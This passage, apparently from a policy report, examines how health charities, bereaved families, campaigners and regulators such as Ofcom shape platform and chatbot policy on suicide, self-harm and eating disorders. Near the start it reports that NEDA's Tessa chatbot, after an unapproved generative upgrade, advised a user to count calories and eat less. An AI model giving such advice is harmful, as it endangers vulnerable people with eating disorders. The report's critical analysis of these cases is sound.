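In a randomised trial with about 700 women, the course reduced concerns about weight and shape among those at risk. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health*, which reports a trial of a similar chatbot, more cautiously describes Tessa as showing potential to prevent eating disorders.

In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, upgraded its systems to include a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so the chatbot could write replies that no clinician had seen. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Elizabeth Thompson, said Cass had made it without the charity's knowledge or approval, according to WYSU's version of the NPR story (2023). She told TheWrap, in *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, that the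 arrangement had allowed "zero opportunity for generative programming". Without the contract, it is hard to know who was right. Either NEDA had agreed to a feature it did not understand, or its supplier could replace a tested product with an untested one without telling the charity.

On 29 May 2023 the activist Sharon Maxwell posted on Instagram that Tessa had advised her to count calories and eat less than she burned each day. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took the chatbot down the next day. According to The Washington Times (2023), Thompson said the advice went against the charity's policies and core beliefs, and that NEDA had seen nothing like it among more than 2,500 earlier users. She also blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot. Some people may well have tried to trick it, but anyone running a chatbot for people with eating disorders should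 expect questions about losing weight.

NEDA knew enough about eating disorders to recognise the advice as harmful at once, but it had no way to find out that the software had changed. The generative feature dated from the previous year, so it may have been running for months before a member of the public exposed it. The failure also came at a bad time, because NEDA had announced that it would lay off its helpline's staff, as Global News reported in *Eating disorder AI chatbot disabled after giving out weight-loss advice*.

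The rule-based version was not perfectly safe either. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* disputes whether Tessa was ever purely rule-based, because the chatbot used a proprietary algorithm to vary its replies. When one user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends, Tessa encouraged her to keep recognising her great qualities. That reply was useless and possibly hurtful, but a prewritten reply is easier to find and correct than one the software composes for a single user.

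The trial tested one version of Tessa, so its results are weak evidence about the version that replaced it. Anyone who advises on an AI model faces the same problem, because developers update their models often. A health organisation that puts its name on a chatbot needs a contract that requires its approval for changes, and needs to repeat its safety tests after each change. NEDA believed that it already had a promise from the supplier, so a promise alone would not have been enough.

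### Taking money from technology companies

boyd's explanation of why Crisis Text Line created Loris begins with a shortage of money. Large technology companies were sending it users in crisis, often without paying towards the cost, and seemed to think that "traffic was a good enough gift". The other ways to raise money had drawbacks. Billing insurers would have failed the many texters without insurance, and several groups wanted to buy the data outright, which the board refused.

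The best argument for taking companies' money is that their referrals add to helplines' costs. If a platform or chatbot refers thousands of people to a helpline, someone has to answer them. A payment from the company covers part of that cost, and a helpline that refuses it may have to leave more people waiting. Margaret Meagher of Crisis Text Line raised the same problem about AI tools in 2026.

Samaritans and the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline have both taken money from platforms, while Meta has provided technology for Thrive and publicity for #chatsafe. The public usually learns less about the amounts. Samaritans names its original corporate funders, but its 2025 report on the programme does not give the sums. Crisis Text Line does not publish the size of a gift without the donor's permission, under its *Donor Confidentiality Policy*. Donors may have good reasons to want privacy,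 but the size of a gift matters when the donor is a company that the charity advises or might criticise. A charity with an income of £10 million could easily do without £50,000 from a company, but it would have to close services if it lost £3 million.

Personal connections also need to be disclosed. Reierson showed that the 2019 paper on Crisis Text Line's data sharing had left out several authors' links to the charity, including two who sat on its clinical advisory board. The journal published a correction but found no wrongdoing that would justify a retraction. Trujillo was more forthcoming in her later letter, where she declares that she used to work for an investor in Loris and has never held shares in the company.

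The main argument against health organisations taking company money is that they may avoid criticising a company they depend on. This is difficult to test, because withheld criticism leaves no record. The company also gains a respected name to mention when others criticise it, as it does with an advisory council.

But funding does not prove bias, and Samaritans' record is evidence against it. The charity used research from the programme to lobby for the UK's Online Safety Act, and says it helped to get suicide and self-harm content onto the Act's list of priorities. That listing imposed duties on the large platforms that had paid for the programme. Samaritans also lobbied successfully for the Act to cover small, high-risk sites, which the large platforms would have found easier to support.

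How a health organisation is paid probably matters as much as who pays it. A charity can spend a fixed grant whether or not the donor prospers, though it may worry about renewal. Crisis Text Line's shares in Loris would have paid off only if the company succeeded, and the company's product depended on the charity's data. The shares therefore gave the charity a financial reason to keep sharing data, which an ordinary grant would not have done. Health organisations could reasonably accept grants from AI developers but refuse shares or payments tied to use of a product. They should publish the amount and length of each grant, and keep the right to publish unwelcome findings without the funder's approval.

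## Public pressure from bereaved families, journalists and researchers

A charity that needs a company's money may hesitate to criticise it. Bereaved parents and journalists usually have less reason to hold back, and they can put public pressure on a company by harming its reputation. Meta can choose its advisers and keep their advice private, but it can't stop bereaved parents from giving interviews.

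Public pressure is harder to resist when health evidence supports it. A company can express sympathy over one death and treat it as exceptional, but that is difficult if research suggests the same material puts other users at risk. Evidence can also help critics turn their anger into a request for a specific change. It makes agreeing easier for the company too, since following experts' advice looks better than giving in to a newspaper.

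Such campaigns tend to need prominent, repeated stories about one death, and they often blame a single culprit. Safe-messaging guidelines warn against this kind of coverage.

### Molly Russell and Instagram's ban

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from north-west London, died in November 2017. Her family had seen no obvious signs of severe mental health problems. They later found that she had been looking at material about depression, self-harm and suicide on Instagram and other sites.

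The story reached a wide public fourteen months later, on 22 January 2019, when the BBC published Crawford's *Instagram 'helped kill my daughter'*. It reported that Molly Russell's father, Ian, held Instagram partly responsible for her death. Instagram replied that it did not allow content that promoted or glorified self-harm or suicide. Russell also objected to the software's recommendations. In *Family of Molly Russell calls for greater protection* (2019), a statement from the family's law firm, Leigh Day, he compared them to the way someone who shows an interest in a sport sees more and more posts about it.

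On 27 January Matt Hancock, the health secretary, told six technology companies to "purge this content once and for all" and warned that the government could legislate. Papyrus, a youth suicide prevention charity, said about 30 families had contacted it in the previous week believing that social media had played a part in their children's deaths, according to BBC's *Mental health*. On 4 February Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, admitted in the Telegraph that the company was not finding enough harmful images before other people saw them. On 7 February, 16 days after the first BBC report, he announced the ban on graphic images of self-harm.

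On 27 January 2019, Instagram told the BBC that expert advice was why it did not remove certain content. Eleven days later, in *Changes We're Making to Do More to Support and Protect the Most Vulnerable*, Mosseri (2019) gave expert advice as the reason for removing some of it. He wrote that Instagram had focused until then on helping the person who posted, and needed to think more about the people who saw the post. The experts had not necessarily changed their minds, because the same people may give different advice when a company asks a different question.

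Facebook had consulted experts for years without banning these images. A Telegraph investigation that exposed self-harm accounts on Instagram several months earlier had not led to a ban either, according to Kelleher (2019) in *Instagram Chief Admits the Company Needs to Do Much More*. By February, a child who had died had also been publicly named, her father was willing to speak, and a minister was threatening a new law. Davis, the company's head of safety, acknowledged that it had called the experts together because a girl had died in the UK.

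The family's influence is harder to separate from the government's. Kelleher stresses that Mosseri promised changes only after Hancock's warning, but Hancock was responding to the Russells' story, which had appeared only five days earlier. Instagram might also have reached the same decision anyway, but more slowly, since it said on 27 January that it was already reviewing its policies.

The experts probably narrowed the ban. A literal purge could have removed people's accounts of their own distress, which the experts unanimously wanted to protect. Hancock accepted this after Instagram acted, saying that "we need to be led by what the clinicians and experts say", according to the BBC's *Instagram vows to remove all graphic self-harm images from site*.

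Some campaigners also advised the companies. Ged Flynn, chief executive of Papyrus, supported the Russells' campaign in January and was listed among the experts Facebook consulted. Pressing the company in public and advising it in private may be more effective than doing either alone.

### What the inquest heard

An inquest in England establishes how someone died and does not decide who is legally liable. Molly Russell's took place in September 2022, almost five years after her death. It had been due to start that April, but Meta handed over data about her Instagram account too late for the family's lawyers to review it. The data was equivalent to 36,000 pages, according to Leigh Day. Pinterest had disclosed its records years earlier. Public pressure had led to a new rule in 16 days, but it had not got Meta to release this data in time.

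In her last six months, Molly saved, shared or liked 16,300 posts on Instagram. Of these, 2,100, or more than eleven a day, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. The figures come from *Molly's Inquest*, a day-by-day account by the Molly Rose Foundation, the charity set up in her memory. They count only posts she responded to, so they don't show how many others she saw or how many Instagram's software chose for her. Pinterest's role is clearer because it sent her an email headed "10 depression pins you might like".

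At the inquest into Molly Russell's death, Judson Hoffman, a Pinterest executive, admitted that the site had not been safe when she used it. Elizabeth Lagone, Meta's head of health and well-being, apologised only for the posts that had broken Instagram's rules. She said most of the rest came from people describing their own struggles. When the coroner asked whether she was saying this material was safe, she replied, "Yes, it's safe" (Mellor, 2022, *After a 14-year-old Instagram user's suicide, Meta apologizes*). Navin Venugopal, a child psychiatrist who gave expert evidence, disagreed. He thought the material had probably put Molly at risk and made her feel more hopeless.

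Lagone defended leaving such posts up by saying Instagram had heard "overwhelmingly from experts" that removing them could add to people's shame. This fairly summarised what experts had told the company in 2019, but their advice was about what people should be free to post. It does not justify repeatedly showing those posts to a depressed 14-year-old. Instagram had recognised this difference in February 2019, when it said it would stop recommending even non-graphic self-harm content.

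The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that Molly died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". His subsequent *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* describes "binge periods" of posts, some of which the platforms' algorithms had selected without her requesting them. He found that the material had probably harmed her mental health and "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way".

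These words set a fairly low threshold. They mean that the material made a real contribution to her death, but not that it was the main cause or that she would have lived without it. The family went further in Leigh Day's *Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online safety*, saying that technology platforms had been "formally held responsible for the death of a child". Even so, the conclusion meant that Meta could no longer describe the link between its service and her death as only a grieving father's belief.

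### How the companies answered the coroner

Walker sent his report to the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter on 13 October 2022. It raised six concerns:

- Children and adults were using the same platforms.
- The platforms did not verify ages when people signed up.
- They did not match content to a user's age.
- Their algorithms supplied content together with adverts.
- Parents could not see or control what a child was viewing.
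- Parents could not link a child's account to their own in order to monitor it.

Walker asked the government to consider new laws and an independent regulator, and suggested that the platforms consider regulating themselves in the meantime. As coroner, he could not require any recipient to make changes, but each had 56 days to say what it would do and when, or to explain why it would do nothing. This is close to a comply-or-explain rule, under which a company must follow advice or publish its reasons for not doing so.

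Most of the protections described in Meta's *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2022) already existed. For example, users under 16 started on the stricter of two settings for sensitive recommendations, and parents could see whom their teenager followed if the teenager agreed. Meta would not create a separate platform. New users still supplied their own date of birth. Instagram asked for proof of age if it suspected that a user was under 13, or if a user tried to change their age from under 18 to 18 or over. A 14-year-old who claimed to be an adult when signing up might never have faced either check.

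Snap (2022) also listed mainly existing measures, though it promised parents more controls within months. It argued that Apple and Google were better placed to check ages in their app stores. That may be right, but it left the coroner's concern for other companies to address.

Twitter submitted its *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2023) in February, after an extension. It argued that teenagers who discuss their mental health are better off sharing a platform with adults, who can support them. Twitter listed its helpline prompt, #ThereIsHelp, among its protections without mentioning that the prompt had disappeared for several days the previous December. It also said experts had helped develop its suicide policy, but not that it had dissolved its council of outside advisers two months earlier.

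Pinterest's reply, *Regulation 28 Report concerning Molly Russell* (2022), was the most specific, with five commitments for the end of 2023. One was to develop ways to show teenagers less depressive content, for example by not offering "more like this" after they viewed it. Another was to have an outside firm test its moderation of suicide and self-harm content. No other company offered an outside test, but Pinterest did not promise to publish the results.

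Ian Russell called the replies to the coroner, particularly Meta's, "underwhelming and unsurprising", according to LBC's *Responses to coroner call to prevent future deaths 'underwhelming'*. By January 2023 he saw regulation as the only way to end the platforms' "inertia", Malay Mail (2023) reported.

Meta later moved towards one of Walker's requests. In January 2024 it said it would block self-harm content for teenagers, according to Michigan Public (2024). Meta had told the coroner by letter that it was considering age limits for more kinds of content, so the inquest may have helped. But the announcement came 15 months after Walker's report, and the UK had since passed the Online Safety Act, which gave Meta another reason to act.

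### *13 Reasons Why*

Health experts led the criticism of *13 Reasons Why*, a Netflix drama about a 17-year-old girl's suicide. Netflix released the first season on 31 March 2017, and it became the company's third most popular show of the year across 32 countries, according to *Suicide portrayal in the Canadian media*.

The first season of *13 Reasons Why* showed a suicide graphically, although experts had long advised film-makers not to. According to *Investigating Viewership of Season 3 of "13 Reasons Why"*, it also departed from newer advice to warn viewers and tell them where to find help. Many public-health organisations published warnings about the season. In the three weeks after its release, internet searches related to suicide rose by 19%. These included searches for helpline numbers, so some of the increase may have come from people looking for help.

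In spring 2019 Jeffrey Bridge, a researcher at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio, and his colleagues published a study of US suicide rates before and after Netflix released *13 Reasons Why* in March 2017. They took monthly figures for three age groups from January 2013 to December 2017 and used the months before the release to forecast what would have happened without the series. Among 10- to 17-year-olds, suicides exceeded the forecast in April 2017 and over the rest of the year. Only boys showed the increase, although the team had expected girls to be more affected because the main character is a girl.

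Daniel Romer, a media researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the forecast was too low. Suicide among young men had been rising for years and rose especially fast in 2017, so a forecast that missed this would make the series appear responsible for deaths that had other causes. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, removed the long-term trend and the correlation between neighbouring months. The rate for boys in April was still 0.173 above what he expected (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.335). But it had been only 0.006 lower in March, before the release, and the confidence interval for that difference included zero. He found a smaller rise for girls in April, which could have been due to chance.

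Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, replied that Romer had reproduced their main result, the April increase among boys. They said their models did account for the trend, and that Netflix had advertised the series to young people throughout March. They also cited a second study by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, which found an association in both sexes among people aged up to 19.

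In his response, *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"*, Romer (2020) doubted that trailers could do as much harm as the series itself. Twitter discussion of the show and searches about suicide did not rise until April. He added that the forecasting method allowed only for a straight-line trend, while the rise among boys had been getting steeper.

Romer's point about March is serious, and monthly figures can't settle it because they don't show whether the deaths in April came before or after many people had watched the series, or whether those who died had seen it. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a review of 27 articles, found reports of both harm and benefit, including more willingness to seek help, but concluded that the methods were too limited to establish cause. Romer disputed the size and source of one effect, but he still thought the series had probably done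 more harm than good to vulnerable young women.

None of this research isolates the effect of the scene that experts most wanted removed. If Bridge and colleagues are right that advertising explains the deaths in March, some of the harm occurred before people could watch the scene. The case for removing it rested more on older evidence about graphic detail.

Netflix removed the suicide scene from *13 Reasons Why* in 2019, about two years after the series was released. *The Historical Significance of Titicut Follies in Psychiatric Treatment*, an article about censorship, attributes the decision to criticism from mental health and suicide-prevention experts. Netflix acted before Romer published his reanalysis. Waiting for researchers to agree would have been a mistake, because the series didn't need the scene and, if the experts were right, keeping it put young viewers in danger.

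### When public pressure works

Both campaigns obtained a change, as did the pressure on Twitter and Crisis Text Line in 2022. The coroner's report achieved less.

| Case | Main demand | Likely cost of agreeing | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, 2019 | Remove harmful images | Low for a ban on graphic images, higher for enforcing it | Ban announced after 16 days |
| Netflix, 2017–2019 | Remove a graphic scene | Low | Scene removed after about two years |
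| Twitter, 2022 | Restore the helpline prompt | Low, because the feature already existed | Restored within days |
| Crisis Text Line, 2022 | Stop sharing data with Loris | Possible future income | Sharing ended within three days |
| Coroner's report, 2022 | Separate platforms, verified ages and parental control | High | Mostly existing measures, with new commitments from Pinterest |

The weak response to the Telegraph's earlier investigation suggests that an identifiable victim helps, but one is not essential. The girl in *13 Reasons Why* was fictional, and no particular death led Twitter to restore its prompt. In the successful cases, critics could point to something specific that the company should remove, restore or stop doing, so anyone could see whether it had at least announced the change.

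Cost seems to matter more. The coroner had a real child's death, thousands of pages of records and a psychiatrist's evidence, far more than Netflix's critics had. But verifying every user's age would be expensive and would drive some users away, and a separate platform for teenagers would mean rebuilding the service. Even Pinterest, the most willing to change, promised neither. Crisis Text Line did give up possible income, but it depended on texters' trust.

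Another explanation for the companies' caution in 2022 is that Parliament was already debating the Online Safety Bill, and a company might reasonably wait to see what the law required before redesigning its service. The pattern is plausible, but five cases can't prove it, especially since these are well known and campaigns that failed early would be less likely to become so.

Pressure can also push a company beyond what experts recommend, because removing too much is often safer for a company under scrutiny than leaving up a post that a newspaper might find. Pinterest told the coroner that it would now remove references to self-harm or suicide in artwork, memes or jokes, where it had previously only limited their distribution. Taken literally, this would cover someone's drawing about surviving a suicidal crisis. The experts Facebook consulted in 2019 would probably have wanted to protect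 such a drawing if it was not graphic, and research on the Papageno effect supports sharing stories of survival. Pinterest did not say whether any expert had asked for the stricter rule.

Public pressure is least useful for getting companies to enforce their new rules. In February 2019 the BBC asked Mosseri whether he would resign if graphic self-harm content was still on Instagram in six months. He said he would have "a long thought" about how well he was doing. That October he reported that Instagram was acting on twice as much suicide and self-harm content as before. Yet in 2024, five years after the ban, Instagram removed none of Digitalt Ansvar's test posts. Few newspapers would repeat such an elaborate test every year.

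## Regulation of platforms and chatbots

A regulator, unlike a newspaper, can keep checking whether a company enforces its rules, demand internal records and impose fines. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 gives Ofcom, the communications regulator, these powers over social networks, search engines and other services where people post or look for material. Health organisations had asked for some of the Act's protections for years. To become law, their advice had to be written as criminal offences, categories of content and procedures, which was easier for some of it than for the rest.

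### From advice to legal duty

Intentionally encouraging or assisting suicide is a crime in the UK. Ofcom (2026) gives examples of posts likely to qualify, such as instructions posted to help another person die, or a reply that urges on a user who has written about suicide. Under the Online Safety Act, platforms must take proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering such posts, limit how long the posts stay up, and swiftly remove any they know about. Encouraging serious self-harm is now also a priority offence, and Ofcom's *New priority offences* combines the guidance on the two.

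The word "intentionally" makes the offence narrower than safe-messaging guidelines. WHO advises journalists to leave out the method whatever their motive, because the risk to a vulnerable reader is the same. A grieving user who describes how a friend died may go against that advice without committing a crime. For adults, the Act largely leaves such posts to the platforms' own rules.

The duties to children also cover legal content. Since 25 July 2025, services that children are likely to use have had to prevent them from encountering content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-injury or eating disorders. This does not include stories of recovery. A platform can therefore leave a post up for adults while having to keep it from a 13-year-old. Meta's defence at the Molly Russell inquest did not make this distinction.

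Depressing posts are harder to classify. In 2019, Facebook's experts could not settle what to do about "sad memes". The Act does not list such posts, but Ofcom identified depression content as harmful to children in April 2025. In October 2026, Ofcom recommended adding depression content to the Act's priority list, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026).

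The Act requires a company to assess the risk of illegal content on its service and then take measures against the risks it finds. Existing services had to complete this assessment by 16 March 2025. Ofcom's codes of practice recommend measures, but a company may use alternatives if they also fulfil the duty. This is close to a comply-or-explain rule, except that Ofcom can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

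Search engines must also display crisis information, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom updates guidance on protecting people from online suicide and self-harm material*. No such law applied to Twitter when it dropped its helpline prompt in 2022, but a search engine serving the UK would risk breaking the law if it did the same today.

A weakness of this system is that companies assess their own risk. By December 2025, no service had rated itself as high-risk for exposing children to suicide or self-harm content, according to WiredGov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector*. Ofcom suggested that some companies had justified their low ratings poorly. Parts of the children's code apply only to medium- or high-risk services, so a company that underrates its risk also reduces its obligations.

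Five of six platforms have promised to notify Ofcom when they update their risk assessments before making significant changes. Slaughter and May's *Protecting children online* notes that this goes beyond what the Act requires. It could give Ofcom a chance to object before a product reaches children. OpenAI's council had no such chance when Sam Altman announced adult mode.

Health organisations can influence Ofcom's regulation at several points. Ofcom has to consult before it writes or amends a code, and anyone may respond. It also asks for research, and its *Call for evidence* (2026) gave outsiders a month to submit evidence on how often children encounter harmful content and how it affects them. During an investigation, Ofcom can use a charity's evidence against a company.

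Under this arrangement, unlike with an advisory council, the company does not choose the experts or the questions. But Ofcom also hears from the companies and has to consider cost, human rights and whether a measure is precise enough to enforce, so a charity may be right about the health evidence and still not get the measure it wants.

### The suicide forum

Ofcom's first investigation under the Act concerned an online suicide forum, which it has decided not to name. In May 2026 Ofcom described the forum as reportedly linked with more than 130 deaths in the UK, citing the Molly Rose Foundation. The foundation gave a figure of at least 164 that month. The forum may not have been the only or main cause of any of these deaths, but several coroners had mentioned it in their reports.

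Ofcom began investigating an online suicide discussion forum on 9 April 2025, about three weeks after the illegal-content duties took effect (*Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum*, 2025). The forum's US-based provider repeatedly claimed that UK rules did not apply to it. Ofcom disagreed because people in the UK could use the forum and its content posed a material risk of significant harm to them.

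On 1 July 2025 the forum introduced a geoblock to keep out visitors from the UK. At first it showed them a message promoting ways around the block, but it removed the message after Ofcom intervened.

Ofcom accepts geoblocking as an alternative to protecting UK users. In October 2025 it said the forum's block had made people in the UK less likely to encounter the material, and that it was monitoring whether the block stayed in place. The Molly Rose Foundation says Ofcom scaled back its investigation after the block appeared. Computer Weekly reported the foundation's complaint that Ofcom was "failing to take the necessary steps" to deal with the continuing threat.

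On 4 November Samaritans gave Ofcom evidence that people in the UK could directly open a mirror site, a copy of the forum at a different web address. Ofcom (2025) verified the evidence and found that the copy was available until at least 12:18 p.m. on 6 November. That day it announced that it was treating the investigation as a priority. By 7 November UK users could no longer access the copy.

This is unusually clear evidence of a health organisation's influence, because Ofcom recorded what Samaritans submitted, when, and what happened next. It reflects less well on Ofcom, which had been monitoring the block for four months when a charity told it about the copy.

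Ofcom issued a provisional decision on 27 February 2026, gave the provider ten working days to respond, and fined it £950,000 on 13 May. Ofcom had considered evidence from Samaritans, the Molly Rose Foundation and the Mental Health Foundation, and had checked the forum itself over 13 months. Illegal content was present throughout that period, including instructional material, some of it years old. The provider had pinned or reposted many of these items, so it almost certainly knew about them.

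In *Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement*, Antoniou (2026) stresses that Ofcom's findings rested on more than the fact that people were discussing suicide. The provider had also failed to assess its risks properly, remove illegal posts quickly or give users an easy way to report them.

When Ofcom imposed the fine, registered users in the UK could still log in despite the block. Ofcom ordered the forum's provider to comply by 28 May and began preparing to ask a court to make internet providers block the site. The forum then closed the login route. On 20 July Ofcom (2026) announced that the vast majority of people in the UK could no longer reach the forum and that Ofcom had no further legal options.

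Ofcom had directed the forum to assess its risks and moderate its posts, or find other ways to comply. Health organisations had been asking platforms to take such steps for years. The forum could avoid them by blocking access from the UK, and Ofcom has not reported any improvement in the content shown to users elsewhere. The case therefore changed practice for people in the UK, but did not bring about the change in content policy that experts would have wanted.

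The geoblock is still worth having because it puts an obstacle in front of people who may be in a temporary crisis. Major search engines have also removed links to the forum. Ofcom has told internet providers that its rules on equal treatment of web traffic allow them to include suicide material in their content filters. But visitors who disguise their location can still reach the forum, as can a very small number of registered users for technical reasons. The geoblock cannot count as a lasting change until mid-2028, two years after the forum made it effective.

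### Why Ofcom could go no further

Before a court can order internet providers to block a site, Ofcom must show that the site is still breaking the law and poses a serious risk. The Act covers a service only as it operates in the UK or affects people there. Once the forum had shut out almost all UK users, Ofcom concluded that it no longer had grounds for an order, however dangerous the content remained.

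The provider had not paid its fine by the 12 June deadline, but non-payment alone is not a ground for a blocking order. Ofcom considered asking for an order that would take effect automatically if the forum removed its geoblock, but the Act does not provide for one. The forum could therefore readmit British visitors by changing a setting, and Ofcom would then have to establish a new breach before going to court.

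On 6 October 2026 Oliver Griffiths, Ofcom's group director for online safety, sent a House of Lords committee a list of possible changes to the law. The table lists his suggestions (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*) beside the problems they address.

| Current limit | Suggested change |
|---|---|
| Ofcom can seek a court order only while a breach continues | Allow a pre-emptive order against a site that has blocked UK users but could easily readmit them |
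| Failure to pay a fine is not enough for an order | Make non-payment a ground in itself |
| An interim order needs about as much evidence as a full one | Allow one in urgent cases where Ofcom has grounds to suspect a breach |
| The law does not expressly provide for orders that extend to new copies of a site | Confirm that Ofcom can add copies without returning to court |
| Even urgent action depends on a court | Consider letting Ofcom require interim action itself, with safeguards |

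The pre-emptive order would have made the most difference in the forum case. It would also let the state block a site that was not breaking the law at the time, so Parliament would need to limit it carefully. The forum's record of incomplete blocks is a good reason to allow such an order there, but a site that had withdrawn from the UK to avoid paperwork should be treated differently.

Griffiths also disclosed that Ofcom had issued 31 fines totalling more than £7 million to 11 providers but had collected only £135,000, less than 2% of the total, from two of them. Most of the services that Ofcom had pursued were small and based abroad, and some companies had arranged their affairs to avoid enforcement.

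Large technology companies would find it harder to ignore Ofcom, because they usually have UK assets that courts can seize and would lose far more by shutting out British users. The forum case shows how weak the law can be against a provider with little to lose in the country, but it is weaker evidence of how Meta or OpenAI would respond to the same order.

Campaigners objected to both the delay and the outcome. In the Molly Rose Foundation's *Ofcom fines online suicide forum £950,000 after campaign by survivors*, chief executive Andy Burrows welcomed the fine but said the process had taken "an interminable amount of time". The foundation said more people had died while the investigation dragged on. Adele Zeynep Walton, who lost her sister in 2022 and spoke for a group of families and survivors, asked for criminal sanctions. The group also wants a public inquiry into the state's failure to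 protect people from the forum.

After the July announcement, Burrows said the decision would "result in more lost lives" (Bennett, 2026, *Ofcom says no further legal action after forum geoblock*). Suzanne Cater, Ofcom's director of enforcement, had said in the announcement that Ofcom had used its powers "to the fullest extent possible". Responding to the general complaint that it works too slowly, Ofcom told the Lords committee that it has to consult, gather robust evidence, respect human rights law and let companies respond before it decides.

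Those duties explain part of the delay, and the limits of the Act explain why Ofcom, by its own reading, could not obtain an order in July 2026. But they do not explain why it took a charity to discover that people in the UK could open a copy of the forum.

### Did children's feeds change?

Far more children use TikTok and Instagram than visit suicide forums, so the Act's effect on what those platforms recommend could matter more than its effect on any single forum.

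In August 2025, the Molly Rose Foundation published an audit of the videos that Instagram and TikTok recommend to teenagers. Its researchers used accounts that posed as a 15-year-old girl who had already engaged with posts about suicide, self-harm and depression. They judged 97% of the videos recommended in Instagram's Reels feed and 96% of those in TikTok's main feed to be harmful. They collected the material before the children's duties in the Online Safety Act took effect, so the audit can serve only as a baseline for judging the Act.

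The percentages apply to teenagers who have already shown an interest in such material, not to typical 15-year-olds. The foundation also chose what to count as harmful, and included depressing posts that the Act does not list. Even so, vulnerable teenagers most need the protection of these duties, and the result resembles what the coroner found in Molly Russell's account.

Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) compares a survey of about 1,400 children aged 11 to 17, taken before the duties began, with one of about 1,600 in November and December 2025. In the first survey, 30% recalled that in the previous four weeks they had seen at least one of the kinds of content that services must now keep from children, such as suicide content or pornography. In the second, 31% did.

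Only children aged 12 and over were asked about suicide content, and 6% recalled it in both surveys. The figure for self-harm content was 11% before the duties. For the later survey, Ofcom gives 11% in one place and 14% in another, so it either stayed the same or rose. The proportion of children who said that harmful content of any kind had reached them through their personal feeds was about the same, at 37% before and 35% after.

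Among children who had seen the most serious kinds of content, the share who said they had seen it on TikTok rose from 35% to 42%. The shares for YouTube and Facebook each fell by seven percentage points, and Instagram's did not change.

The second survey took place only about four months after the duties began. Ofcom's first statutory review, *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), came out in October and covered nine months. It again found no significant change in the proportion of children who encountered harmful content, EconoTimes reported.

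But these surveys could miss the most important kind of improvement, a fall in the number of harmful posts each user sees. Suppose a girl saw 40 posts about self-harm in four weeks of spring 2025 and one post in four weeks that winter. She would count as exposed both times, so the headline figure would stay the same even though her feed had become much safer. Ofcom is considering whether to ask about repeated exposure in future surveys. Repeating the foundation's audit with the same kind of accounts would measure the change more directly.

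Age checks did become more common. The share of children with social media profiles who said they had been asked to prove their age rose from 41% to 51%. A study by the charity Internet Matters, summarised in ESCB's *Online Safety Act Report 2026* (2026), also found that families were noticing more safety features. But many families considered the age checks easy to get around, and children were still encountering harmful content.

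In October 2026 the Molly Rose Foundation asked Ofcom to open a separate investigation into TikTok's recommendation algorithm. A coroner had just said that suicide-related material on TikTok could have influenced a 14-year-old girl who died. According to EconoTimes' *Molly Rose Foundation Urges TikTok Algorithm Inquiry After Girl's Death* (2026), Ofcom was already investigating the company's child-safety measures.

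In evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026), people who helped to create the Act mostly blamed the way Ofcom has used it. Damian Collins, who chaired the committee that examined the draft law, objected to Ofcom's view that platforms need not look proactively for illegal content, pointing out that the Act includes a duty to prevent users from encountering it. Jeremy Wright, a former minister, said the Act allowed more action than Ofcom was prepared to take. He also suggested that harms might be multiplying, in which case an unchanged figure could hide some progress.

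These witnesses have an interest in defending their own law. Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work shaped it, offered a more specific explanation, that Ofcom had concentrated on the measures the Act spelled out, particularly removing illegal content and checking ages. Her account fits the evidence from children, who report more age checks but little change in what they see in their feeds. Woods also warned that enforcement had only just begun, which makes it too early to call the approach a failure.

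### The case against the Act

The main free-expression objection is that the Act punishes companies for leaving up too much but does little to punish them for removing too much. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026), Graham Smith, a lawyer who writes about internet law, reviews the dispute and notes that a user's right to free expression is at stake whenever a platform acts on a post to satisfy the Act. That user may be in distress and have broken no law.

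On a small support forum run by a volunteer, one member might write about wanting to die and another might reply that they understand completely. The volunteer has to judge from a few words whether the reply is meant to express sympathy or encourage suicide. Removing it could deprive both people of support, but leaving it up could expose the volunteer to a complaint or an investigation. A cautious volunteer will remove it, even though the experts Facebook consulted in 2019 would probably want such conversations to continue.

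The government once estimated that the Act would cover 100,000 providers worldwide. About 25,000 were in the UK, and 80% of those had fewer than ten employees. A volunteer who runs a helpful forum but cannot manage the Act's paperwork could close it or, if it is based abroad, block UK visitors, as the suicide forum did.

Smith also argues that people must be able to predict what a law requires of them. When the Children's Commissioner for England complained that Ofcom's code for children read like a technical document for companies, Smith replied that a code is meant to tell companies exactly what to do. This helps explain why some health advice becomes law more easily than the rest. A regulator would struggle to fine a company for sounding insensitive, but it can check whether a site has a reporting button.

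The Act provides some protection against excessive caution by calling for proportionate measures and obliging Ofcom to consider human rights. In the forum case, Ofcom acted against instructions and encouragement that few free-speech campaigners would defend. But Ofcom surveys children about harmful posts they saw, not about supportive posts that platforms removed, so it could mistake excessive removal for success.

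### Crisis protocols for companion chatbots

New York and California have passed laws requiring companion chatbot companies to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. The table lists their main requirements as enacted.

| | California (SB 243) | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis protocol | Prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, refer users at risk to a crisis service, and publish the protocol | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer users to a crisis service |
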